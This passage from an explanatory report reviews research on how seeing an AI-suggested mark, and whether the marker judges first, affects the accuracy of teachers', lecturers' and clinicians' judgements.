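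The comparison in these experiments was with another student's performance, not another marker's judgement of the same work, so they do not show that a lecturer would move away from an AI mark. They do suggest a risk in telling lecturers to look for the software's mistakes. A lecturer who concentrates on differences might move too far from the AI mark and give 67 to an essay she would otherwise have marked at 64.

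In Haar's later experiments, participants questioned simulated students and then graded them. They asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well, especially early in the exam. Haar saw this as evidence for the selective-search theory of anchoring. That theory has since failed several replications, but the behaviour is relevant even if the theory is wrong. Essay markers choose which paragraphs to reread, much as these participants chose their questions, and a low AI mark could affect that choice.

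### What independence is worth, and what it costs

A mark given with the first mark in view can be at least as accurate as one given independently. Ofqual had 32 examiners try different ways of handling challenges to exam results, using scripts that candidates had challenged in 2014. It estimated each script's true score by averaging the marks that several examiners gave to clean copies.

The most accurate procedure was to have two examiners mark a clean script independently and then agree on a mark. An ordinary review, with the original marking visible, came a close second, behind by about 5% to 6% of scripts on Ofqual's measure. Both did better than a single examiner marking a clean copy, even though that procedure should have had an advantage, because each clean mark also counted towards the average used to judge it.

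The likely reason is that a review draws on two people's work, while a single clean re-mark discards the first person's. The reviewer may also notice a mistake in the original marking without making a new one. But the benefit depends on the quality of the first mark. These scripts had already been through an exam board's marking process, so the result applies to an AI mark only if that mark is of similar quality.

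Two independent markers cost more than one, and estimates of the benefit vary. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) found strong evidence from the 1940s to the 1980s that double marking is more reliable than single marking. In a 1960s experiment on biology essays, for example, the average correlation between teachers was 0.64, and rose to 0.84 when the researcher averaged their marks in pairs. Later studies found much smaller gains. The largest study, by Black, used more than 512,000 marks from live exams and found only small improvements in reliability.

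Double marking everything would roughly double what exam boards pay examiners, and Newton (1996) argued that it would need to be very much more reliable to justify the cost. In universities, Partington (1994) thought double marking unnecessary where departments had published mark schemes and external examiners. The case for it is probably stronger for essays than for tightly specified answers, because a second opinion adds little where markers already agree. Blind markers in Vidal Rodeiro's study disagreed far more in English than in Classical Greek.

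Ofqual's review also mentions Lamprianou's 2004 suggestion that a human examiner and marking software could each mark every script, which would avoid the cost of a second examiner. But the software can replace a second examiner's independent opinion only if the human examiner marks without seeing the software's mark. Evidence from human markers suggests that seeing it first would make the examiner's mark considerably less independent.

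## What happens when the first mark is labelled as AI-generated?

In the re-marking studies, examiners knew that the marks already on the scripts came from other examiners. A lecturer might take a mark from software more or less seriously than one from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed every teacher a wrong mark, told some that a colleague had given it and others that an AI system had, and measured how far the teachers corrected it. Teachers corrected a mark that was too low less if told it came from AI, but the label made no detectable difference when the mark was too high.

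### Five answers and a wrong mark

The researchers recruited teachers from ordinary day schools through official mailing lists, regional school boards and professional forums. They gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, which took a median of 7.2 minutes. Each teacher first marked a sample exercise with no suggested mark, so the researchers could measure how generously that teacher marked. Survey software then randomly assigned each teacher to one of four versions of a second exercise in their own subject.

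The second exercise had five answers, and a list beside it showed which were correct. In the harsh scenario four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 out of 10. In the lenient scenario only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Both scenarios came with a mark of 5, which was three points too low in the harsh scenario and three too high in the lenient one. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

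No AI system produced the 5. The researchers designed the scenarios with three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist, and used ChatGPT-4o to check that language models make similar mistakes. Real AI marks may be more or less accurate than a colleague's, but the study attributed the same error to both, so any difference in the teachers' response came from the label.

The outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

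gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in either scenario. In the harsh scenario, a teacher who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who raised it to 8 had a gap of 0. The formula ignores direction, so marks of 6 and 10 both give a gap of 2.

### How much of the error remained

The table shows the average gaps and expresses each as a percentage of the 3-point gap that would remain if nobody changed the mark. The last column gives the difference between the labels, adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data).

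| Scenario | Gap, human label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 (46%) | 1.584 (53%) | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 (64%) | 1.813 (60%) | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

In the harsh scenario, Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger under the AI label (the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384). The raw difference was 0.200, or about 14%. Both estimates are legitimate because the software assigned the labels at random and the adjustment mainly removes chance differences between the groups. On either estimate, most of the gap also appeared when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark.

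An average gap of about 1.5 could arise if half the teachers kept the 5 and the other half gave 8, which would look more like automation bias. It could also arise if everyone gave something close to 6.5, which would look more like anchoring. The averages don't show which happened.

It's also hard to translate the result into university marks, because a three-point error on a ten-point scale is far larger than most disagreements between lecturers. Nobody has tested whether the effect of the label grows in proportion to the error, but if it does, the label would add about a tenth of the error to the final mark. An essay worth 64 that the AI marked at 58 would then end up 0.6 of a mark lower than if a colleague had given the 58. That would seldom matter for one essay, but it could move some students below a grade boundary if the software marked too low throughout a large course.

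The interval for lenient marks runs from a reduction of 0.627 to an increase of 0.412, so the AI label could have had as large an effect there as in the harsh scenario without the study detecting it. When the researchers analysed both scenarios together, the label's effect differed significantly between them, but the interval is too wide to show how large that difference is.

Teachers also ended further from the fair mark in the lenient scenario under both labels, possibly because lowering a 5 to a 2 can turn a pass into a fail. In comments at the end of the survey, some teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to mark with discretion. A teacher who thinks this way might hesitate to give anyone 2 out of 10, regardless of who suggested the 5.

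### Which teachers deferred more to the AI label?

In the harsh scenario, the extra gap under the AI label was 0.463 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers, and 0.486 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The extra gap was small and not significantly different from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

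These results might worry universities, where many lecturers have postgraduate degrees and essays are common. However, an effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues point out that some of the confidence intervals overlap and advise caution. Monash University's press release for the research, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omits that caution and describes younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Its headline also goes beyond the evidence, since the label made no detectable difference to lenient marks and teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one.

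The humanities result fits the theory that a suggested mark has more influence when several marks seem defensible. But humanities teachers here used the same kind of checklist as everyone else, with each of the five answers already labelled correct or incorrect. The task gave them little extra room for judgement, so if they really did defer more, they may have brought the habit from their usual marking.

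### What a comparison of labels leaves out

Every teacher in the main task saw a 5, so the experiment measures the effect of the AI label, not the effect of seeing a mark. If teachers would have had an average gap of 0.4 in the harsh scenario without a suggested mark, then the 5 pulled marks a long way under both labels. But they might have had a gap of 1.4 anyway, perhaps because they thought one wrong answer deserved a heavy penalty. In that case, a 5 from a colleague had almost no effect on the average gap, and only the AI label increased it. The published averages are compatible with both possibilities.

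Goulas and colleagues write that teachers "anchor strongly" on the suggested mark. This is plausible, given how consistently anchoring appears in other experiments, but they had no comparison group with which to measure it. The sample exercise at the start cannot serve as a baseline, because it was a different piece of work. Nor can a weight of advice or an anchoring index be calculated, because every teacher saw the same suggested mark of 5 before marking.

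Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the checklist, so those who left a large error had missed or rejected an obvious correction. Some may have assumed that the answers carried different weights, but the result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. A lecturer marking an essay has no such checklist and must decide for herself what is good or bad about the argument, and the AI mark could affect that decision. Her uncertainty might make her rely more on the AI mark, or it might make her read more carefully and trust her own view. An experiment with a checklist cannot show which is more likely.

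Each teacher also marked only one exercise after seeing a suggested mark. A lecturer with 80 scripts might notice by the tenth that the software is harsh and start to compensate, or she might check less and less as the batch goes on. The teachers had no chance to do either. They also knew that their marks would not affect a real student.

Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) publicly registered their plan for the study, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, before collecting data. They planned to split 600 teachers into two groups, one for each label, and measure how close the teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The published study instead measured distance from the fair mark. This changes little, because the two distances add up to 3 for any mark between the first grader's 5 and the fair mark.

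The division into harsh and lenient scenarios matters more. The public part of the registration mentions different scenarios but does not specify that the first mark would be too low in some and too high in others, though the private part may. If the two adjusted effects are averaged, the AI label increases the gap by only about 0.1 points. The main finding therefore depends on analysing harsh marks separately, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

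### Did teachers think the AI was more able?

After entering their mark, teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and understanding on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate factor. For ability, the estimate is a product:

indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability)

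In the harsh scenario, the indirect effect through ability was 0.218, which Goulas and colleagues describe as about 73% of the label's total effect. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143, or about 47%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the perceptions, which overlap heavily, were analysed one at a time. Both percentages are also slightly too high because they use 0.300 as the total effect, while the direct and indirect effects in the mediation analysis add up to about 0.34. With that total, the shares would be about 64% and 42%.

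The researchers say the AI label made the harsh grader seem more competent, so teachers left more of its error in place. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both scenarios, so the first number in the product is negative. For the indirect effect to be positive, the second number would have to be negative too. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able ended closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader because it seems competent.

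Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller in the harsh scenario than in the lenient one, and suggest that harshness can look like competence. This might help explain why the two scenarios differed, but it does not explain the 0.218, which comes from comparing the AI and human labels within the harsh scenario. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics could reverse the sign of the first number, but that would be surprising because the software assigned the labels at random.

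When the first mark was lenient, teachers who rated the grader higher on any of the five qualities tended to leave larger gaps. Teachers generally rated the AI lower on all five. Each indirect effect was negative, so lower opinions of the AI went with better correction of its mark, but the label's overall effect was not distinguishable from zero.

The researchers collected the ratings of the grader after the marks so that questions about the grader would not influence the marking. But a teacher who has just kept a 5 has a reason to think well of whoever gave it, so the rating may be a result of the decision and not its cause. The researchers call the mediation results suggestive. Because they assigned the labels at random, the study provides good evidence that calling a harsh mark AI-generated changed what teachers did, but it doesn't establish why.

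Megalokonomou gave a different account in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. She said teachers rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh, and "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The survey supports the first part. On average, teachers were neutral about whether AI could grade fairly (0.03 on the same scale) and slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03), although 48% used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. But these averages cannot show that the teachers who distrusted AI were the ones who deferred to it. A university would still be unwise to assume that lecturers who say they are sceptical of AI will catch its errors.

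### Trials that include teachers working without AI

The researchers have since registered two trials that could separate the effect of seeing a mark from the effect of its label. In the first, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have schoolteachers mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, software would randomly assign the teacher to see no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. They hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers.

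Comparing the first two conditions would show how far an AI mark shifts teachers' marks. The researchers also planned to make some AI marks accurate and others inaccurate, which would show whether teachers can tell which to follow. A teacher who moves towards every AI mark by the same amount relies on it too much when it is wrong and perhaps too little when it is right. Teachers would mark more accurately if they followed only the accurate AI marks.

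In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a larger trial in which a planned 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third would have access to an ordinary chatbot, and a third to an assistant the researchers had set up to give either "fair" or "harsh" guidance. The trial would also vary the student's name to test whether AI increases or reduces name-based bias.

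Comparing the fair and harsh groups would show how much AI guidance can shift marks for identical work, and comparing each with the unaided group would show which kind of guidance shifted them. However, having access to an assistant differs from seeing a mark beside the essay, because a teacher can choose what to ask the assistant or ignore it. The trial also has no lenient assistant, so it cannot test whether teachers accept harsh advice more readily than lenient advice.

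The first trial was due to end in January 2026 and the second in July 2026. Neither registry entry gives any results. Both trials recruit schoolteachers, so even a clear result might not apply to lecturers.

### Teachers who saw real AI scores

An earlier experiment reached a more favourable result, using scores that an AI system had actually produced. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students, all on one topic. Ten university students training to be teachers and five experienced high-school English teachers first marked the essays alone. They then saw the AI system's scores, its confidence in each score and its explanations, and could revise their marks.

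The researchers compared everyone's marks with the marks experienced teachers had already given the essays. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The trainees' average rose from 0.53 to 0.66, a statistically significant improvement. The experienced teachers' average rose from 0.71 to 0.77, which was not significant (p = 0.13). The AI system scored 0.73 on its own.

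The trainees improved but still did worse than the AI. By this measure, they would have done better to adopt its scores outright, so relying on AI too little can also be a mistake. After revising their marks, the experienced teachers did slightly better on average than either they or the AI had done alone. But there were only five of them, so this is weak evidence either way about whether teachers and AI complement each other. The reported p-value matches a test that treats the marks before and after as coming from different people. Testing each teacher's own change would probably have been more sensitive.

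Two features of the experiment may have made the AI look more helpful than it would be elsewhere. First, the researchers had trained their system on other essays from the same collection, so it had learned the habits of the teachers whose marks served as the standard, and following its scores brought markers closer to those habits. GPT-4, given the rubric but no such training or example essays, reached only 0.53 on the wider collection, roughly what the trainees managed alone on their 50 essays. Second, nobody revised their marks without seeing AI scores, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the essays again.

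The experienced teachers' marks also became more alike, which Xiao and colleagues count as a benefit. But five people who move towards the same number will agree more whether or not it is right. None of the scores in the Chinese study was deliberately wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that unreliable AI feedback could mislead markers. Their results are compatible with those of the Greek experiment, because the Chinese scores were fairly accurate and moving towards them usually helped. Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so any movement towards it was bound to look like a failure.

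The Chinese markers also saw the AI's confidence scores. On essays where its confidence was low, the experienced teachers agreed with the standard more closely (0.68) than the AI's more detailed scoring did (0.55), and the trainees did about as well as the AI (0.57). The experienced teachers rated the confidence scores as the most helpful part of the system, at 4.8 out of 5. The Greek teachers saw only a mark of 5, with no indication of how reliable it was.

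### What is known about university markers

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned university lecturers to mark the same work with or without seeing an AI mark. Some similar trials tested other effects. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a field experiment in which university teaching assistants finished grading before they saw any AI feedback, because the course's instructors were worried about over-reliance. The AI could therefore affect the assistants' comments but not the marks they had already given.

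In another trial, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants did see AI judgements against the rubric, and several said they would rather the tool be too strict than too lenient. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment with trainee teachers on the order of judgement and AI advice, but it concerned teaching decisions more broadly.

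Lecturers may see other machine-made numbers beside an essay, such as the percentage in an AI detector's report, which is meant to indicate how much of the text AI wrote. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* examines these reports. Because the percentage concerns who wrote the essay rather than how good it is, a shift in the mark after seeing it would not be anchoring on an AI mark. Seeing it could still lower the mark if the lecturer then reads the essay with suspicion.

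The closest evidence from working lecturers comes from a British trial of AI marking tools, reported by Times Higher Education. Universities had to keep a human in charge of AI marking but otherwise faced few restrictions on how they took part. The findings included concerns that AI feedback might influence academics who should be reviewing it critically, and that human oversight might prevent the tools from saving time. These are observations from practice, and the trial did not measure what marks the same lecturers would have given unaided.

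## Is it better to mark first and see the AI mark afterwards?

A provisional mark gives the university a record of what the lecturer thought before she saw the AI mark, but it doesn't necessarily make her final marks better. To find out, researchers would have to show some markers the AI mark before they judged the work and others only afterwards. No published experiment on marking appears to have done this. The trials that Goulas and colleagues registered, including *Teacher Biases and AI*, vary whether teachers get help from AI and in what form, but not when they get it. The experiment with trainee teachers did vary the order, and according to its title, judging first made them less susceptible to misleading advice, but it was not about marking. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine and from volunteers.

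### Essay markers who judged first

In two studies, people marked essays before seeing AI marks, though neither study had an AI-first group for comparison. In one, by Xiao and colleagues, trainee teachers' marks improved after they saw the AI scores. In the other, a field experiment, seeing the AI's grades made no clear difference.

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied an organisation that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools in Ghana. Its staff and former teaching fellows used a detailed rubric to grade applicants' answers to six essay questions from 1 to 5. For some of the 697 applications, they recorded a grade, saw GPT-4's grade, and then chose a final one. They overrode GPT-4 in most cases. Seeing its grades slightly increased the time they took and did not significantly improve the organisation's hiring. When GPT-4 alone decided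 who went through to interview, hiring success was about 11 percentage points, or 73%, higher than with human grading.

The evaluators seem to have rejected good advice, but the experiment cannot show that they did so because they had already committed to a grade. They had another reason to distrust GPT-4, because they came to mark down essays written with a language model and GPT-4 did not. About 60% of applicants had used one, and the evaluators were about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's recommendation on those essays. In addition, the experiment measured success by how applicants did at interview and afterwards, which a university mark isn't meant to predict.

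### Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first or second

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed comparison of the two orders among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, each X-ray showed. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate group of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

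| Measure | AI first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

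*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

The small difference in agreement may understate the effect of order, because only about 7% of the findings were present and most of the agreement concerned findings that few radiologists would have reported anyway. A better test compares findings just above and just below the 60% threshold. The AI's confidence in both was almost the same, but it flagged only those above the threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's results first were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it. For those who made their own diagnosis first, the difference was 11 points. This second group seldom changed their minds after seeing the flags, so their 11-point difference probably partly reflects differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point gap between the groups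 is therefore a better guide to the effect of order than the 24 points.

Seeing the AI's answer first raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that showing the AI's answer first would produce more correct answers overall as long as the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because one of the figures has a standard error of four points.

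The group that diagnosed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those that had differed. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement. The AI's overall accuracy was 94% and the group's was 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained. By the study's standard, the group should have revised far more of their diagnoses.

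With only 19 participants, the study could miss differences large enough to matter, and its researchers used a looser threshold for statistical significance, 10% instead of the usual 5%. The direction of the main result is believable because it agrees with most of the earlier work that Fogliato and colleagues review. In that work, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had judged first, and Green and Chen found that judging first made predictions slightly more accurate. An earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference between judging before and after seeing the AI's advice. The participants in all three experiments were members of the public.

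Recording a provisional diagnosis did not make the task take longer, which surprised the researchers. But radiologists had to study the X-ray in either workflow. A lecturer who skims because she has an AI mark would lose the time she saved if she had to mark first. She might also find the software less useful, as the radiologists did. The gap in their usefulness ratings between the two workflows was wider for the last few X-rays than for the first few.

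### Volunteers given a wrong verdict

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI assessment that is sometimes plainly wrong. Participants read descriptions of criminal cases, each with seven witness testimonies in the first experiment and five in the second. One group first confirmed or modified an AI assessment of the case, then gave a judgement without the AI's support. The other group did these steps in reverse order. Among the cases that Agudo and colleagues scored in the first experiment, the AI assessment matched the testimonies in two and contradicted them in one.

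Incorrect AI support made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. The second experiment was preregistered, so the researchers are less likely to have chosen their analysis to suit the result. As in the Greek study of schoolteachers, participants had the information they needed to spot the error.

The design was much better at revealing harm than benefit, because when the AI was right, the testimonies already pointed to the right answer and its support could add little. The AI-first group also had to click "confirm" or "modify" before judging for themselves, and people who have just confirmed an assessment may be reluctant to contradict it. This step reasonably imitates software that asks a lecturer to approve a mark, but the effect may come partly from the click and not only from seeing the AI's answer.

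### Why people sometimes move away from advice

In these experiments, people who saw the AI's answer first tended to stay closer to it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found the opposite in five studies of people making estimates. Some participants made their own estimate, saw advice and could then revise. Others saw the advice before forming an opinion. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended close to it.

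This is compatible with anchoring, which is measured against judgements made without any number, whereas Rader and her co-authors compared people who saw advice first with people who saw it second. The result of that comparison can depend on how good the advice is. Suppose a lecturer would give an essay 60 unaided and the AI mark is 59. If she marks first, she sees 59 as confirmation and keeps her mark or moves to 59. If she sees 59 first, she may start from it, look for reasons why it might be too high or too low, and end at 56. Now suppose the AI mark is 45. She might move up only to 54 if she sees it first, but come down only to 58 if she has already recorded 60.

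*Some Advice on Advice*, a research summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people who judged before seeing advice were less influenced by bad advice and did not move away from good, middle-of-the-road advice. They were also more accurate than people who saw the advice first, though both groups did better than people who got no advice. The finding counts against the idea that people always stick too closely to what they see first, but it still favours marking first.

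The proposed mechanism is a difference in people's confidence in the advice, which statistically accounted for the effect in the second study. Someone who has already arrived at 60 has a reason to trust a 59 because the two judgements nearly agree, whereas someone who has only the 59 has nothing to compare it with and may doubt it and adjust. This kind of statistical analysis cannot prove that confidence was the cause. The explanation also assumes that people start from the advice and adjust, and Röseler and colleagues rejected the standard version of that theory.

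Lecturers seem most likely to push their marks away from the AI's when they have to type in their own, especially if they distrust the software or feel they should show that they haven't just copied it. This should be less common when they can approve the AI mark with one click. The radiologists could not have shown the effect in the same way because they could only answer "present" or "absent", whereas a lecturer marking an essay out of 100 can move slightly away from the AI's mark.

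### The cost of committing to a number

People often discount advice in favour of their own view, and their estimates would be more accurate if they gave it more weight, according to earlier research summarised in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022). Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why the radiologists in their study rarely revised their initial judgements. Returning to a finished task takes effort, and people tend to look for evidence that supports what they have already decided. They also cite research in which people regretted decisions more after reversing them, even though reversing led to better outcomes.

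How much accuracy a lecturer loses by ignoring the AI mark depends on how well she marks. In the earlier illustration, with typical errors of 5 marks for the lecturer and 8 for the AI, ignoring the AI mark adds only 0.8 of a mark to her typical error. If the figures were reversed, as might happen with a new marker and well-tested software, the best combination of the two marks would still have a typical error of about 4.2, but a marker who ignored the AI would have a typical error of 8. Marking first therefore sacrifices little accuracy when the marker is accurate, but could sacrifice much more when she is weak, unless she is willing to revise her mark after seeing the AI's.

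*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025), measured how 227 radiologists weighed AI predictions. They read chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had certain conditions, sometimes with access to an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists.

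The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see its predictions, their own estimates moved closer to them, narrowing the average gap by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who were confident that a condition was absent.

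To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. Leaving out a constant and random error, it is

log(final odds) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds on own evidence)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is also measured on a log scale. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to what she already knew. The estimates were 0.26 for b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and 0.87 for d, the weight on the radiologist's own estimate. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI provides independent evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by six. She should raise her estimate to 60%, but with the estimated values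 of b and d she would raise it only to about 32%.

The experiment doesn't show that judging first causes people to underweight AI, because its estimates pool two groups. In one, 35 radiologists read every X-ray without the AI and then again with it. In the other, 33 radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI in sessions at least two weeks apart, so whenever they had the AI's predictions, they had them from the start. Underweighting may therefore occur in either order, and showing the AI mark first is not a reliable way to prevent it.

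The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Lecturers could easily do the same. If an essay is fluent but thin, its style may raise both the lecturer's mark and the AI's. She gives it 70, sees that the AI has also given 70, and becomes more confident, although both marks may be too high for the same reason.

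This also affects how far she should move when the two marks differ. If the lecturer's errors and the AI's have a correlation of r, the best weight for the AI mark becomes

w = (σh² − rσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2rσhσa)

If the lecturer's typical error is 5 marks, the AI's is 8, and their errors are uncorrelated, the AI mark should get the earlier weight of 0.28. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.10, and above about 0.63 the lecturer would do best to ignore the AI mark. A department therefore cannot tell whether a lecturer who barely changes her provisional mark is being stubborn or is right to do so until it knows how strongly her errors correlate with the AI's.

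Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate a statistical formula could be if it combined the AI's predictions with radiologists' unaided estimates. It would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. A university could try something similar only if it recorded lecturers' unaided marks.

### Physicians who trusted a test more than an AI

In a newer study, *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have urinary tract infections. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions, received another piece of evidence, and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, and gave both the same accuracy.

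Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. Those who used it counted the same information twice when they saw both the AI prediction and another signal that added nothing to it.

Every physician made a judgement both before and after seeing the evidence, so the study compares an AI with a familiar test but does not test whether order matters. It does show that an average weight of advice can hide large differences between people. If a department found that its lecturers moved 20% of the way towards AI marks on average, a third of them might not be moving at all while the rest moved 30%.

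The physicians gave AI less influence than a familiar source, while the Greek schoolteachers corrected less of the error in a harsh mark when they thought it came from AI. This might be because only the physicians had judged first, but the studies also differed in profession, task and what they compared AI with, so they cannot show that order was responsible.

### Keeping the provisional mark from the software

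Marking first has another weakness if the software has access to the lecturer's mark when it generates its own. The lecturer's mark then becomes the anchor, so the two marks are no longer independent. In Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, people who included a number of their own when asking for advice gained less from averaging their opinion with the adviser's, because the two shared some error.

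Language models may respond in a similar way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests models that score a piece of text from 0 to 5. In some conditions, the researchers also give the model an earlier score, chosen at random but always below the level needed for acceptance. The paper concludes in its subtitle that prior scores compromise the independence of the evaluation. However, when the researchers give the model an earlier score, they also tell it that the text is a revision and which attempt it is, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score.

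Lecturers who use a general chatbot are most likely to reveal their own mark when they ask for a second opinion. For example, someone who has carefully marked an essay at 64 may ask, "I gave this 64. Does that seem right?" Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that thinking independently first can make this mistake more likely, because people then have their own view in mind when they ask for help. Lecturers who mark first should therefore give the software the essay and the rubric, but not their provisional mark.

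### Which order protects against which error

| Error | Order that protects better | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong AI mark | Mark-first | Fogliato and colleagues; Agudo and colleagues; Rader and colleagues |
| Pushing away from a good AI mark | Mark-first | Rader and colleagues |
| Giving a good AI mark too little weight | AI-first in one small study, but not dependably | Fogliato and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues |
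| Treating shared evidence as independent | Neither | Agarwal and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Letting the lecturer's mark influence the software | AI-first, or mark-first with the provisional mark hidden | Reif and colleagues; *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* |

On this evidence, marking first is the better default for a competent lecturer, provided that she looks at the work again when the AI mark is far from hers. The case for it is strongest for essays. Among the radiologists, order mattered mainly for the findings on which experts were most likely to disagree. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it in 73% of their answers if they saw the AI first and 64% if they diagnosed first. For easier findings there was virtually no gap. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it fits the theory that anchors have more influence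 when more answers seem defensible. Essays also leave a lecturer the most room to push her mark away from the AI's, as she can choose any mark near it. But the risk of giving the AI mark too little weight is also highest for essays, because a lecturer who disagrees with the software often cannot establish which of them is right.

Marking short answers is closer to the radiologists' task, since the lecturer decides whether each expected point is present. With only one or two marks available, she can hardly move her mark slightly away from the AI's. The radiologists' result on time may not apply to lecturers, because the radiologists could leave most of their 33 answers for each X-ray at a preset "no", whereas a lecturer with 200 scripts would have to enter a provisional mark for every answer. Marking first would also have less benefit where the mark scheme leaves little doubt.

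For calculations, the closest evidence is the experiment with criminal cases. Participants had the information they needed to find the AI's error, but were misled more often when they saw the AI's answer first. Underweighting the AI mark should matter less here. If the marks differ because the lecturer missed a wrong sign in the third line that the software detected, she can check the line and correct her mark. The radiology and physician studies are a poor guide to marking calculations, because their participants had to weigh uncertain evidence and could not settle a disagreement by checking the working.

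## Does the pull make marks worse or better?

A lecturer who moves towards an AI mark takes on some of its errors, but she also benefits when it reflects something she missed. Whether the final marks are more accurate depends on how large the AI's errors are, which essays they affect and how similar they are to her own.

### How accurate are AI marks on essays?

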